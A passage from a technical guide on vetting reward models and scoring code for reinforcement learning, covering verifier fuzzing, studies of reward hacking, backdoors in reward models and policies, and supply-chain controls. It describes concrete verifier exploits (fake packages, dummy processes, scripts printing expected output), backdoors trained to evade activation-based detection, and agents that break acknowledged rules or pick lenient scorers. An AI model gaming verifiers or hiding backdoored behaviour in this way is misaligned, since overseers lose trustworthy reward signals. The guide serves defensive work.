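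The third result was misleading. A validator for JSON, a data format that agents use to call other programs, rejected all 80 wrong calls, but only because it failed to read any of them. The list contained no correct calls that would have revealed this failure. A useful list includes correct answers in many formats, and the report on it should count unreadable answers separately.

Fuzzing can also show which repair removes the most errors. When the study added safeguards to a buggy code checker one at a time, the number of wrong programs it accepted fell from 55 of 100 to 26 once it no longer relied on printed output, and to zero once it ran tests hidden from the policy. For maths, requiring a marked final answer removed most of the errors, while a check for contradictions removed none.

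All of this runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. But the test covers only the kinds of variant that somebody included, and the study did not train a language model to see whether the error rates predict damage. A low error rate does not guarantee that training will go well, since Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse with checkers that initially accepted very few wrong answers. The accepted wrong answers are worth reading for shared features that a policy could learn to repeat. If the code returns a graded score, the team should also compare the exact scores, because a small bonus for a secret word would not show up in a list of passes and failures.

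### Asking a model to cheat

When an agent can edit files and install software, a fixed list of variants can't cover everything it might do, so a team can ask a capable model to attack the scoring. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* for 1,860 tasks from five collections of command-line work. They gave each task to three models, which could not see the verifier's code, and told them to pass the verifier without solving the problem. A judge model then discarded the attempts that had solved the task properly.

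The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which is widely used to compare leading models, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and agreed with the judge every time. In one task, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. In different attempts, the models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like a display server, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

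The 22% comes from models that had been told to cheat, so it is not a forecast of how often a policy would cheat in training. A better attacker would probably find more exploits, as Rajan's audit of programming tasks suggests, so the figure is not an upper limit either. Deciding what counts as an exploit also requires judgement. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends judging by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

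Zeng and colleagues also automated the repairs. Their system first moves the verifier to a separate sandbox and copies in only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. An attacking model, which can now read the verifier's code, looks for a remaining exploit, and a second model proposes a fix. The system accepts the fix only if known good solutions still pass, a fresh model can solve the task without seeing the verifier, and a reviewer finds that the fix keeps the original requirements. The cycle of attack and repair runs for up to 15 rounds.

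GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly cheap model, did this work for 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, performed against the results.

| Share of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that passed | Original tasks | After separating the verifier | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
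| Cheating with access to the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, so it is a sensible first step even for a team that can't do the rest. In the bottom row, an attacker with the code still succeeded in most attempts after the repairs. That row is the most relevant to scoring code from a public registry, because anyone can read that code and the policy may have been trained on it.

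Repeated rounds of attack and repair exposed weaknesses that a single round of repairs missed. In one task, the attacking model disabled the library function that compared the results. The repair replaced it with a new comparison function, but the next attack overwrote that one too, so the next repair put the comparison directly into the test. When the researchers collected attacks first and repaired the verifier only once, the vulnerable library function stayed in use. Opus 5 broke that version in all three attempts, but failed in all three against the version that had been repaired repeatedly.

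Honest attempts matter as much as attacks when testing a verifier, because a verifier that rejects everything is impossible to cheat. Without the three checks on each fix, cheating with access to the code fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success also dropped, to 71.2%. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with the repaired verifiers, so their effect on reward hacking during training is unknown.

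### A trial run with a second scorer

A short trial run shows how the policy responds to the reward. During the run, a second scorer grades the same rollouts, but its scores are not used to update the policy. If the policy starts to exploit the reward, the reward keeps rising while the second score flattens or falls.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CheRRL to study this. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions. A judge model graded each response, and the researchers added a bonus for a chosen feature:

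reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score served as the second scorer. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had passed set thresholds.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
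|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A certain layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A trial of 200 steps would have caught only three of these six cases. In two other runs, which rewarded good wishes on the instruction task and the layout on the health task, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect the behaviour was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. A short trial without problems is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will have none.

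The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurs in successful and unsuccessful responses, and a value above 1 means it is more common in successful ones. Within each task, features with higher ratios became dominant sooner, probably because ordinary training reinforced them along with the good work. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a team could calculate this ratio for a few suspicious features early in a run.

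On a health benchmark, the run that rewarded self-praise fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while a run without the bonus rose to 47.4. Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, was much less informative. For the instruction task, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher on it than the policy trained without a bonus. Its judge model may also reward some of the same habits, so a general benchmark is a poor substitute for a second scorer chosen for the task.

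In CheRRL, the two scores differed only by the bonus, so any gap between them came from the planted bias. A gap between two separately built reward models is harder to interpret, because they disagree for many harmless reasons. If they share a base model or preference data, they may also share the bias, and then no gap will appear. A team should look for a second scorer from another model family, or have people grade a sample.

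Training logs can help detect reward hacking if no second scorer is available. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent only the prompts, responses, rewards and grading criteria, and asked it to find the step at which hacking began. The agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis and searched for the turning point. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

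### Spot checks by a stronger verifier

A better checker, such as a full test suite or a human expert, may be too slow or expensive to use on every rollout. The team can still use it to check a sample and correct the rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which rollouts to check and what reward to give the ones that fail.

Suppose the ordinary checker gives a reward of a for a pass and b for a failure. A hack is a rollout that passes the ordinary checker but would fail the better one. In a group of K answers, k of which pass, each passing answer has the advantage:

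A = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

This formula uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1. With 16 answers, a hack that is the only answer to pass has an advantage of 3.75. The advantage falls to 1.68 if four answers pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. An undetected hack therefore does the most damage in a group where few answers pass, and such a group also needs fewer checks. Li and colleagues recommend starting with the groups that have the fewest passes and continuing until the budget runs out.

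Giving a hack the same reward as any other failure, b, is too mild a correction. Li and colleagues propose 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In one of their experiments, a was 3.5 and b was 0.5, so the corrected reward was −2.5. The table shows a group of four hacks and twelve ordinary failures.

| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
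| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (treated as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (the proposed penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Treating the hacks as failures leaves the policy's hacking rate unchanged, while the penalty lowers it. Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a loophole that let the policy supply its own test function. They started from a Qwen3-4B policy that already cheated in 24% of rollouts and trained it for another 40 steps, checking a third of the passing answers.

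| Answers that the better checker examined | Share of rollouts with hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

The last three rows used the same penalty, and their ranges cover three runs each. Starting with the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks as the random methods, because the number of passing answers fell as the cheating stopped. Both the choice of groups and the penalty mattered. In a separate comparison that checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the hack rate was 46% when hacks counted as ordinary failures and 0.04% with the penalty.

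The method fails if too few passing answers are checked. Checking a fifth of them still worked, but checking a tenth did not. A team can estimate beforehand whether it plans to check enough by calculating, on a sample of about 1,000 prompts, whether the corrected updates would increase or decrease hacking overall. This calculation predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs. On a second task, checking 28% as many answers as a full audit gave accuracy on new problems within about two percentage points of the full audit's.

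These results assume that the better checker is always right. If the checker has a blind spot, the policy will learn to exploit it. Li and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in short runs, with better checkers that took few resources to run. A team that wants to know how common hacks are should set aside a separate random sample, because the groups with few passes contain more hacks than average.

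### Why random tests miss backdoors

If a trigger appears in a share p of all inputs, the chance that at least one of n random tests contains it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Frequency of the trigger | Chance of meeting it in 3,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | about 3 million |

An attacker who wants to use a backdoor in a finished chatbot can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would type, so no realistic number of random tests will find it.

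This calculation is less discouraging for a poisoned reward model. In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, the trigger had to occur in about 5% of the training prompts, so a sample of 100 prompts from such a run would have a 99.4% chance of containing it. But the trigger would be hard to recognise, because a typical reward model misorders about a quarter of ordinary pairs, and one more reversed pair looks like another mistake.

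A team can reveal the pattern by testing many pairs with the same phrase. It would collect the phrases that recur in its own training prompts, add each one to 100 labelled pairs and measure the accuracy again. The poisoned reward models in those experiments fell from about 75% accuracy to 42% or less when the trigger was present, a drop that 100 pairs would show clearly. The test requires only scores from the model, but it would not catch a trigger based on tone or meaning, or one that the policy writes itself.

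Hahm and colleagues looked for triggers in the policy's responses instead. Their policy gave two distinct kinds of response when the trigger was present, so they generated 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and tested whether the internal representations formed two clusters with different rewards. The method flagged 50 prompts, compared with two for a normal policy. Only 44% of the 50 flags were correct, but the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger, "can you", so an investigator would have found it.

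### Comparing the network with a clean one

A more general method, published in September 2026, does not require guessing the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) with those of a clean public model. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then compare the two models on a much wider range of prompts. A large remaining difference suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

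In their main example, the backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested 518 groups of prompts, none of which contained the exact trigger. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter differed from the average group by 6.1 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series differed by 2.7. Someone reading the list of the most unusual groups could have roughly worked out the trigger.

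The method also gave strong signals on the other seven backdoored models when the researchers supplied the actual trigger. It gave strong signals on a model trained to underperform in tests and on one that had learned reward hacking, but much weaker signals on political censorship in two Chinese models.

Haselhorst and colleagues then trained backdoored models to resist detection by keeping their activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This held in their results, but an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st out of 518, where an investigator might not look.

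The method's biggest limitation for a borrowed reward model is that the researchers tested it only on models that write text, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Reward models have the same kind of activations, so the method could probably be adapted, but nobody seems to have tried. It also works best for triggers with a meaning, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that could lead an investigator to it. The researchers warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

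### When honest training strengthens a backdoor

Checking the reward component thoroughly does not help if the backdoor is already in the policy. In experiments that Lai and colleagues published in November 2026, training with an untampered reward turned a barely detectable behavior, consulting an attacker's server, into a dominant one.

The researchers could see the cause in the advantages. For Qwen3-8B, responses that used the server began to earn higher advantages than other responses before server use became common. The usual signs of progress were all good, including accuracy on unfamiliar questions, which rose from about 10% to about 30%. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent across three separate runs.

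The attack works only if the policy has internet access during training, the server stays available, and the server's answers are better than the policy's own. The poisoned examples also have to resemble the training tasks. Training would not strengthen a habit that doesn't improve the reward, and it would eliminate one that lowers it.

Such a backdoor can be much easier to find after training than before. Before reinforcement learning, policies in these experiments consulted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. At that rate, 500 random tests would have a 63% chance of producing at least one call to it. After training, Claude consulted it on 13% of unfamiliar questions, so 30 tests would have had a 98% chance. Testing only the model that goes into training is therefore a mistake. But random tests after training would still miss the selective version of the Qwen backdoor, which never used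 the server without the trigger.

Lai and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of inspecting the training transcripts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 13 of 409 rollouts from the Claude run, but none of the 13 was a call to the server. The classifier looks for harmful content, and asking for help with a maths question is not harmful. The second method used Claude Haiku as an auditor, with instructions the researchers had improved several times. Only one of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%.

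With so few flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%, and even at 23% most alarms would be false. Precision also does not measure how many calls the auditor missed. These were preliminary tests of a small model with general instructions, and Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably have noticed the calls. Simply counting the outside addresses the policy contacted might have worked better than either method, since all the calls went to the same server.

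### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

Better detectors may still miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in any practical amount of time.

The first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily verify. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

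The second result is stronger but applies only to certain simple models that compute many random features of an input and learn from those. In these models, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method with the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

Neither result means that every backdoor is undetectable. Under the first, a team that has downloaded the weights can still search them for a signature check. The second does not cover the large language models that developers build reward models from. Most attacks on reward models also use no secret key and instead train the network on mislabelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies backdoors of this kind.

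A signature would also be a poor trigger for influencing another team's training run, because it would never appear in that team's prompts by chance. The theorem is more worrying for a reward model that grades text from outsiders, who could add a signature to their own submissions. It rules out a general test that could show that any downloaded model has no backdoors, but a team can still catch the cruder backdoors that attackers have used in experiments so far.

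### What a pass is worth

If a team checks n random samples and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, for example, the rate is probably below 1%. This bound applies only to inputs like those sampled and to the policy that produced them.

Such a result can quickly become outdated, as it did in the Qwen run by Lai and colleagues. At 64 rollouts per step, the 144 steps before the first call to the attacker's server produced more than 9,000 clean rollouts. That was enough to put the rate of such calls below 0.04% with 95% confidence, yet the calls then became routine. A team therefore has to repeat its checks as the policy changes, and rerun the earlier tests whenever it updates the reward component.

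| Test | Main cost | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paired responses | About 2,000 short responses and scores for each trait | The reward model has no strong preference for that trait in similar text |
| Fuzzing | An engineer's time and an ordinary computer | The checker grades the listed kinds of answer correctly |
| Attack and repair | Up to 15 rounds of model attacks and repairs per task | Attackers of similar ability rarely succeed with the same information |
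| Second scorer | A trial run with every rollout graded twice | The policy has not yet found an exploit that the second scorer can recognise |
| Stronger verifier | Extra checks on a fifth to a third of passing answers | Hacks that the verifier can recognise are rare at that stage |
| Activation matching | A short training run for each suspect model | The model shows no unusual activity on the prompts tested |

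A small team that borrows a maths checker can manage fuzzing and a few hundred spot checks, which cover the most likely faults. Someone who borrows a reward model should add the paired responses and a second scorer. Attack and repair makes most sense for an environment that many people will use, because one group can do the work and share the improved verifier with everyone.

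## Recording where components come from and limiting what they can do

A test result applies to only one version of a component, so a team needs to make sure that the training job loads the same files it tested. The team also needs to record what those files scored, in case someone finds a fault later. Some faults will get past the tests, so the team should also limit what the scorer can do while it runs.

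### From request to training run

Suppose an engineer wants to use a reward model from Hugging Face to train a customer-service chatbot. The engineer, or an AI agent doing the same job, starts by writing a short request that gives the repository, the exact version and the kind of answers the model will score.

A separate machine with no passwords or company data on it then downloads the files, and the reviewer disconnects it from the internet before opening anything. The reviewer looks for hidden programs, reads the chat template and any Python code, and runs the behavioural tests. If the model passes, the reviewer copies it to an internal store, and training jobs load it from there instead of from the public hub.

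During the run, the trainer logs every score with the rollout, the step number and the scorer's version. A newer version of the reward model requires a new request. Before approving it, the reviewer can score a few thousand logged rollouts with both versions and read the ones whose ranking changed. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, likewise recommends referring to any model by an identifier that cannot change, recording that identifier with the other details of the run, and updating the model only through a formal procedure.

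The internal copy remains available if the owner deletes the original, and it protects the team from a break-in at the hub. In July 2026, an intruder reached some of Hugging Face's internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Someone with enough access to a hub could replace a popular model for everyone who downloads it afterwards. The internal store could be attacked for the same reason, so training jobs should be able to read it but not write to it. Otherwise, one compromised job could replace the scorer for every team in the company.

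### Fixing the exact files

Pinning relies on hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of 64 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A team that records a file's hash can later check that it still has the same file.

On Hugging Face, a commit identifier fixes the state of a whole repository, while a branch name moves with every update and an owner can move a tag. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on long-context language models, uses both commits and file hashes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lists a commit beginning a09a35458c70 and four weight files totaling 15,231,271,888 bytes. Before loading the model, the software recomputes the SHA-256 hash of each file and stops if one does not match. This check also catches a damaged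 download or a colleague's accidental edit.

Few projects go this far. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 fairly popular open-source applications that use pretrained models and found that only 47 of them, or 12%, specified a model version. The share with a fixed version may be lower, since the count includes tags. In 236 projects, the model's name appeared only in the source code, so finding out which models a project used would require searching its code. Teams that train models may be more careful than the developers of these general applications.

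Scoring code needs more entries than a reward model. An environment from Prime Intellect's hub comes as a wheel, a single archive that is easy to hash, but the wheel also lists other packages that the installer downloads separately. Unless the team also pins the version and hash of each of those packages, a pinned environment can still load a compromised library, as happened to users of LiteLLM.

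A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash. If the file already contained a backdoor, pinning that version keeps the backdoor.

### Signatures

A team that downloads a model for the first time has no earlier hash to compare it with. A digital signature helps by linking the files to a publisher, who signs them with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

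The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), the signing program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. To check the model, a user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and verifies the signature. The check fails if any listed file has changed, including the tokenizer or the configuration.

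Publishers lose long-lived private keys, and thieves steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the need for such keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a short time. It also records the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures that somebody else made in its name. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to state which identity should have signed the model. This matters because an impostor can put a valid signature on a fake model using their own account.

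Version 1.0 of the signing software appeared in April 2025, and version 1.1 followed in October with support for hardware security keys. In a July 2026 podcast from OpenSSF (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, said he expected version 1.2 soon. The group also plans a second major version that will combine several signed statements about a model in one file. One difficulty is that somebody could delete an unwelcome line if the file were a simple list with one statement per line.

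Publishers have begun to use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a Google site for sharing data and models, has worked with OpenSSF to create signatures during uploads and check them on its servers. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that users still have to check signatures manually when they download models. One exception is a tool in a Red Hat product that adds the check to labelled jobs before they start. A training team could use this tool too.

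In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, in 5,040 repositories. They then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of using these models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of a model's origin. Some developers had switched on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded a flagged model.

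A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and the one used most often was a test model from Hugging Face itself. The search could have missed rare checks, or checks in a separate download script. But if verification were routine, the search would probably have found some trace of it in so many files.

### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and configuration files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as editable. A borrowed reward model needs this full check because its template determines the text it scores.

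The team may also alter a model after verifying it. To fit a large reward model into memory, engineers often quantise it, which means storing the weights with less precision. The publisher's signature does not cover the resulting file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models in the GGUF format. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and check for an identical result. They all omitted the build environment, which includes the compiler and processor type, and GGUF has no field for it.

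The conversion can be reproducible when enough details are known. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat it for four repositories that disclosed more than most. With only the published details, they reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After supplying a compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

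The easiest solution for a reward model is to verify the original, quantise it in-house, and record the new file's hash along with the tool and settings. The reviewer should then test the quantised file, because rounding the weights can change the order of answers with close scores, and GRPO can turn small score differences into large advantages.

### Statements about how a component was made

A signed file may still come from the wrong source code. Suppose the public code of an answer checker is correct, but its developer's computer is infected and adds a hidden bonus while building the package. An engineer who reads the public code will not find the bonus.

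A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular build service made a file with a given hash from a specific version of the source code. in-toto provides a common format for such statements, with the file's hash in one part and the claim about the file in another. The claim can describe a build, a test result or a conversion from one model to another.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that defines levels of trustworthiness for the build process. At level 1, the publisher supplies a record of how the build ran. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and level 3 adds protections that make it hard for one build to interfere with another or forge its record. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for how a project reviews and protects its source code (SLSA, 2025). Levels for dependencies are still in development, so a high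 level for an answer checker does not yet extend to the packages it imports.

SLSA works better for scoring code than for reward models. Another person can often rebuild a small Python package and compare the result. Retraining a network would be expensive and would probably not give exactly the same weights, since even Liu and Tsai's much simpler conversions depended on the processor. An attestation can still show which training job and data its signer claims to have used. According to its documentation, SLSA covers neither code quality nor producers who intend to do harm.

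### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's parts. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now cover models and datasets too. A company can search these lists to find every product that contains a given component.

CycloneDX is also an international standard, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) is its second edition. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains how to describe a model. An entry can identify the model's repository by commit, list the files in it, name the model's ancestors and describe the training data. Publishers have to use these fields carefully. In the guide's own example of a fine-tuned Llama model, the entry for Meta's original gives no version.

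A reward model is also hard to record in the description of the policy it trained. It is not an ancestor of the policy, because the policy does not inherit its weights, and it is not a dataset. A team can list it as a separate model and describe its role in custom fields, but a tool that tracks only ancestry and data may overlook it.

Both standards are being revised. OWASP planned to release CycloneDX 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. Each claim in the new version comes with the method, the evidence, a level of confidence and the name of whoever made it, so an auditor can disagree with a supplier in the same document. SPDX put the first release candidate of version 3.1 up for review in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), this version updates the sections on AI and datasets and offers 76 ways to describe how two items are related,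 up from 59.

### A record for one reward model

A team can start without either standard by recording the essential facts in a short file. The example below describes an invented reward model, with shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Hugging Face, example-lab/helpful-rm-8b, commit 4f9a…c2 |
| Hash of the file list | SHA-256: 81d0…7e |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (publisher's claim) |
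| Preference data | 310,000 public comparisons, dataset commit 5e1c…09 (publisher's claim) |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License; reviewer checked the terms |
| Format and code | Safetensors; no Python code |
| Tests passed | Ranked 71% of 500 pairs from the team's own policy correctly; no strong preference for brand names or flattery |
| Requested by | Training agent 3 |
| Approved by | M. Okafor, evaluation team, 4 September |
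| Steps scored | Run 14: steps 1–1,200. Run 17: steps 401–900 |

The record marks the entries for the base model and the preference data as the publisher's claims, because a later reader might otherwise assume that the team had checked them.

The trainer should fill in the last row automatically. Engineers change scorers during experiments and may forget to record the change. A configuration file shows what somebody intended to run, which can differ from what ran.

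### When a component turns out to be bad

If the team learns in November that this reward model favours one brand of printer, the last row shows which runs the model affected. Without that row, the team would have to suspect every policy it had trained since September.

Run 14 used the faulty reward model from the first step, so the only clean version of its policy is the one from before training. Run 17 is easier to repair. If the team saved a checkpoint at step 400, it can go back to that point and continue with a better scorer. But if the run lasted 1,500 steps, the team has to repeat 1,100 of them. The faulty reward model scored only 500 of those, but the later steps trained a policy that the model had already changed.

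A simplified formula for one update shows why the team can't just subtract the bad part:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η · g(θ_t, r_t)

Here θ_t stands for the policy's weights at step t, r_t for the scores, η for the step size, and g for the direction in which the training algorithm moves the weights. Because g depends on the current weights, a different score at step 401 changes the policy's answers at step 402 and every update after that. The checkpoint must also include the optimiser's running averages of past updates, because if the team restores the weights but keeps the later averages, some influence of the faulty scores remains.

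The team can use the logged rollouts to decide whether repeating the training run is worth the expense. It can rescore them with a better reward model and count how often an answer's advantage changes sign. If this happens in very few groups, the damage is probably small. The comparison does not show what the policy would have learned with correct scores, because a policy trained on those scores would have written different answers.

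Continuing from the damaged policy with a clean scorer takes less compute than going back to an earlier checkpoint. It may work for a visible habit such as recommending printers, since the new scorer can penalise each recommendation. A backdoor is harder to remove this way because, if the trigger does not appear in the new prompts, the policy never shows the hidden behaviour and the scorer cannot penalise it.

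The team cannot undo some of the consequences. It cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, and its own staff may have used the policy's answers to train further models, which is how OpenAI thinks its goblins spread. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other people had built from the flagged ones in their study. Of the 24 built from one flagged sentiment classifier, only four had moved to the safetensors format.

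Maruseac describes how GUAC, another OpenSSF project, reads signed records to list the models that depend on a particular dataset. The same search would find the policies trained with a faulty scorer, if someone had recorded which scorer each policy was trained with.

### Restricting the scorer while it runs

A scorer is safer in a separate process with its own user account than inside the training program, where TRL runs it by default. The trainer sends it the prompt, the answer and, if needed, a reference answer, and the scorer returns a number for each answer. The scorer has no internet connection, no passwords and no access to the policy's files. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel recommend this kind of isolation for downloaded models in general. They work for Trend Micro, which sells security products, but ordinary container software is enough to isolate a scorer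 this way.

A small custom function in TRL can connect the trainer to this process. It also hides the trainer's step counter from the scorer, which makes it harder for hostile code to behave well at first and change later. The scorer could still count the requests it receives. The team could catch such a change more easily by regularly restarting the scorer from a clean copy and occasionally sending it answers whose scores they already know.

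The setting that lets a repository run its own Python code should stay off. If a reward model cannot run without that code, as with InternLM2-7B-Reward, the reviewer can approve the exact files it needs and allow them only in the isolated process. Scoring code that runs programs written by the policy needs another sandbox for those programs, because the policy may learn to write programs that tamper with the scoring code.

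The trainer should check that the reward model or scoring code returns exactly one finite number for each answer, within an agreed range, and stop the run if it doesn't. A single "not a number" value, which computers return for operations such as zero divided by zero, would spread through the mean and standard deviation to every advantage in the group. The update could then ruin the policy's weights.

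A fixed range also prevents one component from outweighing the rest. Suppose a team adds a style score between 0 and 1 to a safety check worth 3 points. If a fault makes the style scorer return 1,000 for an unsafe answer, that answer beats any safe one with a normal style score. If the style score is limited to its range, an answer that passes the safety check always scores higher than one that fails. The limit helps much less when the reward model is the only component, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards anyway. If the range is too narrow, many answers will reach its limits and get the same score.

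Isolation prevents theft and direct tampering, but the policy is still trained on the scores. Even in a perfectly sealed process, a poisoned reward model can produce scores that train the policy to behave however the reward model's maker intended.

### Separating choice from approval

An agent trying to get a high reported score has a reason to choose a lenient checker, and so does a person with a deadline. Someone else should therefore approve the component, judging it by tests on known answers and without seeing how much it would raise the run's score.

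SLSA's documentation gives an example from ordinary software development. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, redirected payments to himself. A rule requiring a second person to review each change could have stopped him. Someone reviewing the choice of a reward model or scoring code is looking for mistakes and bad incentives as well as theft.

Technical limits are more dependable than instructions, since agents in PostTrainBench broke rules they had acknowledged. The training agent's account should be allowed to read approved scorers and submit requests, but not to add to the internal store or change a test. The agent can then experiment freely within the approved collection. The team still needs a held-out evaluation for the final result.

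A second AI agent can do part of the review, such as writing wrong answers for a checker to grade. It would be a weak approver if it ran on the same model as the first agent and earned credit for the same score, because it could miss the same problems and have the same incentive.

### Which control catches which failure

| Failure | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature | Provenance record | Isolated scorer | Tests and separate approval |
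|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files change after review | Stops it | Stops it unless the attacker can sign as the publisher | Shows which version ran | Limits the damage | No help, since the tests covered the old files |
| Lookalike repository | No help | Exposes it if the team knows the real publisher's identity | May reveal a suspicious origin | Limits the damage | May expose it |
| Malicious code from the start | No help | Identifies the signer | Finds affected machines and runs | Prevents most theft and tampering | Finds some of it |
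| Backdoored weights | No help | Identifies the signer | Finds affected policies | No help | Finds some of them |
| Poor fit to the run | No help | No help | May reveal a mismatched base model or data | No help | Finds most serious cases |
| Errors or hidden terms in scoring code | No help | Identifies the signer | Finds affected policies | No help | Finds many of them |
| Agent picks a lenient scorer | No help | No help | Shows who chose and who approved | No help | Removes most of the opportunity |

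A team can use a signature to confirm that a reward model comes from a well-known laboratory. This is useful because a laboratory with a reputation to protect is less likely to plant a backdoor. But the signature is no evidence that the scores are good, since a laboratory can validly sign a reward model that scores padding above substance.

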